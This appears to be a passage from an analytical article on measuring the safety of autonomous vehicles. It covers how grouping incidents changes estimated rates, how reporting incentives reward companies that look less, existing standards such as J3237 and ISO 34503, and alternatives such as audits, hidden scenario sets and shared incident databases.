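*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, similarly proposes dividing the data by the main variables that affect exposure to risk. This works only where the companies' operational design domains (ODDs) overlap. A shuttle that has never used a freeway has no freeway rate to adjust. If company A were better on freeways and company B in cities, their ranking would depend on the mix of freeway and city driving chosen for the comparison.

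Severity weights could prevent a hundred harmless pauses from outweighing one near miss with a pedestrian. In *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety*, a 2018 post on the 4brad blog, Brad Templeton suggested measuring incidents in dollars per mile, using insurers' existing methods for valuing injuries. He estimated the average cost of insuring a human driver at about 6 cents a mile. But rare deaths dominate the total. At the $9.4 million per life that he cites, one death in a million miles adds $9.40 a mile, more than 150 times his estimate for human drivers. Without that death, the same fleet might look excellent. Templeton acknowledges that a team with few miles could look better than it is.

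### One log, three estimates

Developers could agree on what counts as a surprise and still disagree on whether two surprises are of the same kind. The Good-Turing estimate of what remains undiscovered depends on the number of kinds seen exactly once, so merging or splitting kinds can change the estimate.

Suppose a fleet logs 20 surprises in a million miles. Six involve people in different costumes, five involve different loads falling from vehicles, four involve different handwritten signs and three involve different loose animals. The other two are a sinkhole and a burst water main.

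| How the developer groups them | Kinds | Seen once | Estimated rate of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event separately | 20 | 20 | One every 50,000 miles |
| Costumes, loads, signs, animals, sinkhole, water main | 6 | 2 | One every 500,000 miles |
| "People and animals" and "objects and road conditions" | 2 | 0 | Zero |

All three rows describe the same car and the same drive. A developer that analyses each event in detail could therefore report a rate ten times as high as that of a rival that uses broader labels. The most useful grouping would put two surprises together if a single fix handles both, much like the failure regions of Frankl and colleagues. But engineers may not know whether a fix for a ghost costume also works for a dinosaur one until they test it.

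A shared list of categories would limit this freedom if each event under "other" counted as its own kind. If "other" were a single category, two unrelated new kinds of event in it would count as a repeat. A regulator could also ask outsiders to sort a sample from each company's log without telling them which company it came from.

Repeated events also make counts hard to compare. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A developer could count each of these stops separately or count them all as one because they shared a cause. California's immobilisation reports must now state whether several of a company's cars were immobilised at once, which should help analysts recognise a common cause.

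### The reward for not looking

Suppose two companies run the same software, and each fleet encounters 100 different surprises in a million miles. The first company's reviewers notice 80 of them and the second's notice 10. The published rates are 80 and 10 per million miles, so the second company looks eight times better. If both companies successfully fix every problem their reviewers notice, the first still has 20 left in its cars and the second has 90.

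This can happen without anyone lying, because the second company can employ fewer reviewers, set a higher threshold for saving recordings or tell its test drivers to intervene less. Templeton, who took Google's course for safety drivers, warned that compulsory disengagement reports discourage the caution that those drivers are supposed to show. Rewarding companies for reporting more surprises would be no better, because they could fill their logs with trivial ones, and a company with a well-built car would have fewer to report.

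Outside checks could remove some of the reward. If auditors reviewed a random tenth of each company's recordings and noticed every surprise, they would find about ten in each sample. The first company would already have logged about eight of its ten, and the second about one. With samples this small, the first company's true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the second's from almost zero to 45%. These ranges barely separate a very careful company from a very careless one. Reviewing more recordings would narrow them, but it would be expensive, and auditors could still fail to recognise some surprises.

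### Attempts at common metrics

*The New AV Challenge* (Blumenthal, 2018) argued that a common framework would give the public and policymakers a more consistent view of progress. In June 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 110 people from companies, government, universities and safety organisations to discuss one. *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) records broad agreement that the field needed widely adoptable measures, but "considerable disagreement about the details". Participants generally wanted metrics tied to the operational design domain (ODD) and applied to the whole vehicle rather than its components, but the workshop did not adopt a metric.

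Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics*, found that the field still had no accepted metric or set of metrics, although research on the subject dated back to at least 1967. Several documents do standardise parts of the problem:

- **Which quantities to track.** The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice document, AVSC (2021), mainly to support a manufacturer's own decision to deploy. Smart Cities Dive lists its metrics as crashes, citable traffic violations, the space kept around the vehicle, vehicle control and reaction time.
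- **How to compare with people.** A second document, AVSC (2023), outlines an approach to setting performance thresholds based on how humans drive.
- **How to define each driving metric.** SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), also known as J3237, gives definitions and a taxonomy. It leaves the thresholds, and how to apply the metrics in practice, to the user.
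- **How to describe conditions and manage hazards.** ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe an ODD, which would help with the adjustment for different roads. ISO 21448 standardises the process for dealing with unknown hazards but not the targets.

Two companies could follow J3237 and still publish figures that aren't comparable. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so it would hit the other car in two seconds if neither changed speed. A company that counts every case below three seconds would record an event, but one that counts only cases below 1.5 seconds would not.

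Regulators may eventually reduce this freedom. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to add J3237 and the 2021 AVSC document to the resources in the UN guidance on safety performance indicators. The addition would give assessors common definitions to refer to, but not common limits. These metrics describe how a car drives, so a developer could score well on all of them without having searched thoroughly for defects, because its first design was good or its test routes were easy.

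### Alternatives to a single number

A regulator could instead require a set of measures, such as crashes and surprises for each type of road, the share of planted faults found and the results of an outside audit. The whole set would be harder to manipulate than one figure. A company that stopped looking for surprises would report fewer of them, but auditors would find more that it had missed. However, publishing several measures might not prevent a crude ranking. California required companies to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, but the press still reduced the reports to miles per disengagement.

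Independent testers could search every company's software with the same tools and the same number of simulations, say 10,000. This would stop companies from choosing easy tests, and participants in the NIST workshop noted that independent assessment could increase public confidence. But a single search of each system might not show which has more defects. Suppose the testers have a 30% chance of finding each serious defect, and one company's software has four while another's has two. They would find more defects in the worse system only about 53% of the time, and equal numbers another 31% of the time. The simulator might also suit one company's sensors better than another's.

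The same testers could measure a developer's search more directly if the developer first gave them a sealed list of the defects it had found in an older release. If the testers found 20 defects in that release and 18 were on the list, the developer's estimated detection rate would be about 90%, with a plausible range of 68% to 99%. Leaving defects off the list would only lower the estimate. The estimate would be too high if both searches tended to find the same easy defects. The testers would also need access to software that companies guard closely.

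**Hidden scenario sets** would give every developer the same test. Templeton points out that a new set works only once, because developers then design their systems to pass it. Suppose a car fails 50 of 1,000 hidden scenarios, and its engineers correct only those 50 cases. It would then score 100% on the same set, but still about 95% on a new one. Varying the speeds and positions in the scenarios would expose some narrow fixes. Some participants in the NIST workshop saw no harm in designing for a test that represented real driving, just as car makers already design for crash tests. That is reasonable for common situations, but no fixed set can represent the many rare ones.

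An examiner could keep a large pool of secret scenarios, use each one once and publish only the score. The tests would have to run on the examiner's computers, because a developer could otherwise reconstruct the scenarios from its own logs. Even then, the pool would include only scenarios that somebody had thought of.

**Shared incident databases** can include situations nobody anticipated, because they record what happened on the road. If one fleet meets a new hazard, every other developer can test for it before its own cars encounter it. The company that reports a hazard first may get bad publicity while its rivals benefit, so it would have more reason to take part if the database withheld its name.

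A regulator could also use such a database to compare companies. After each new incident, it could ask the other companies for dated evidence that they had already tested for it. If 50 relevant incidents came from other fleets, and one company had tested for 35 of them and another for 15, the first would have shown more foresight. Because the incidents came from other fleets, neither company could choose them or improve its result by ignoring surprises in its own logs. The regulator would still have to decide which incidents fell within each company's ODD and whether a broadly similar test counted.
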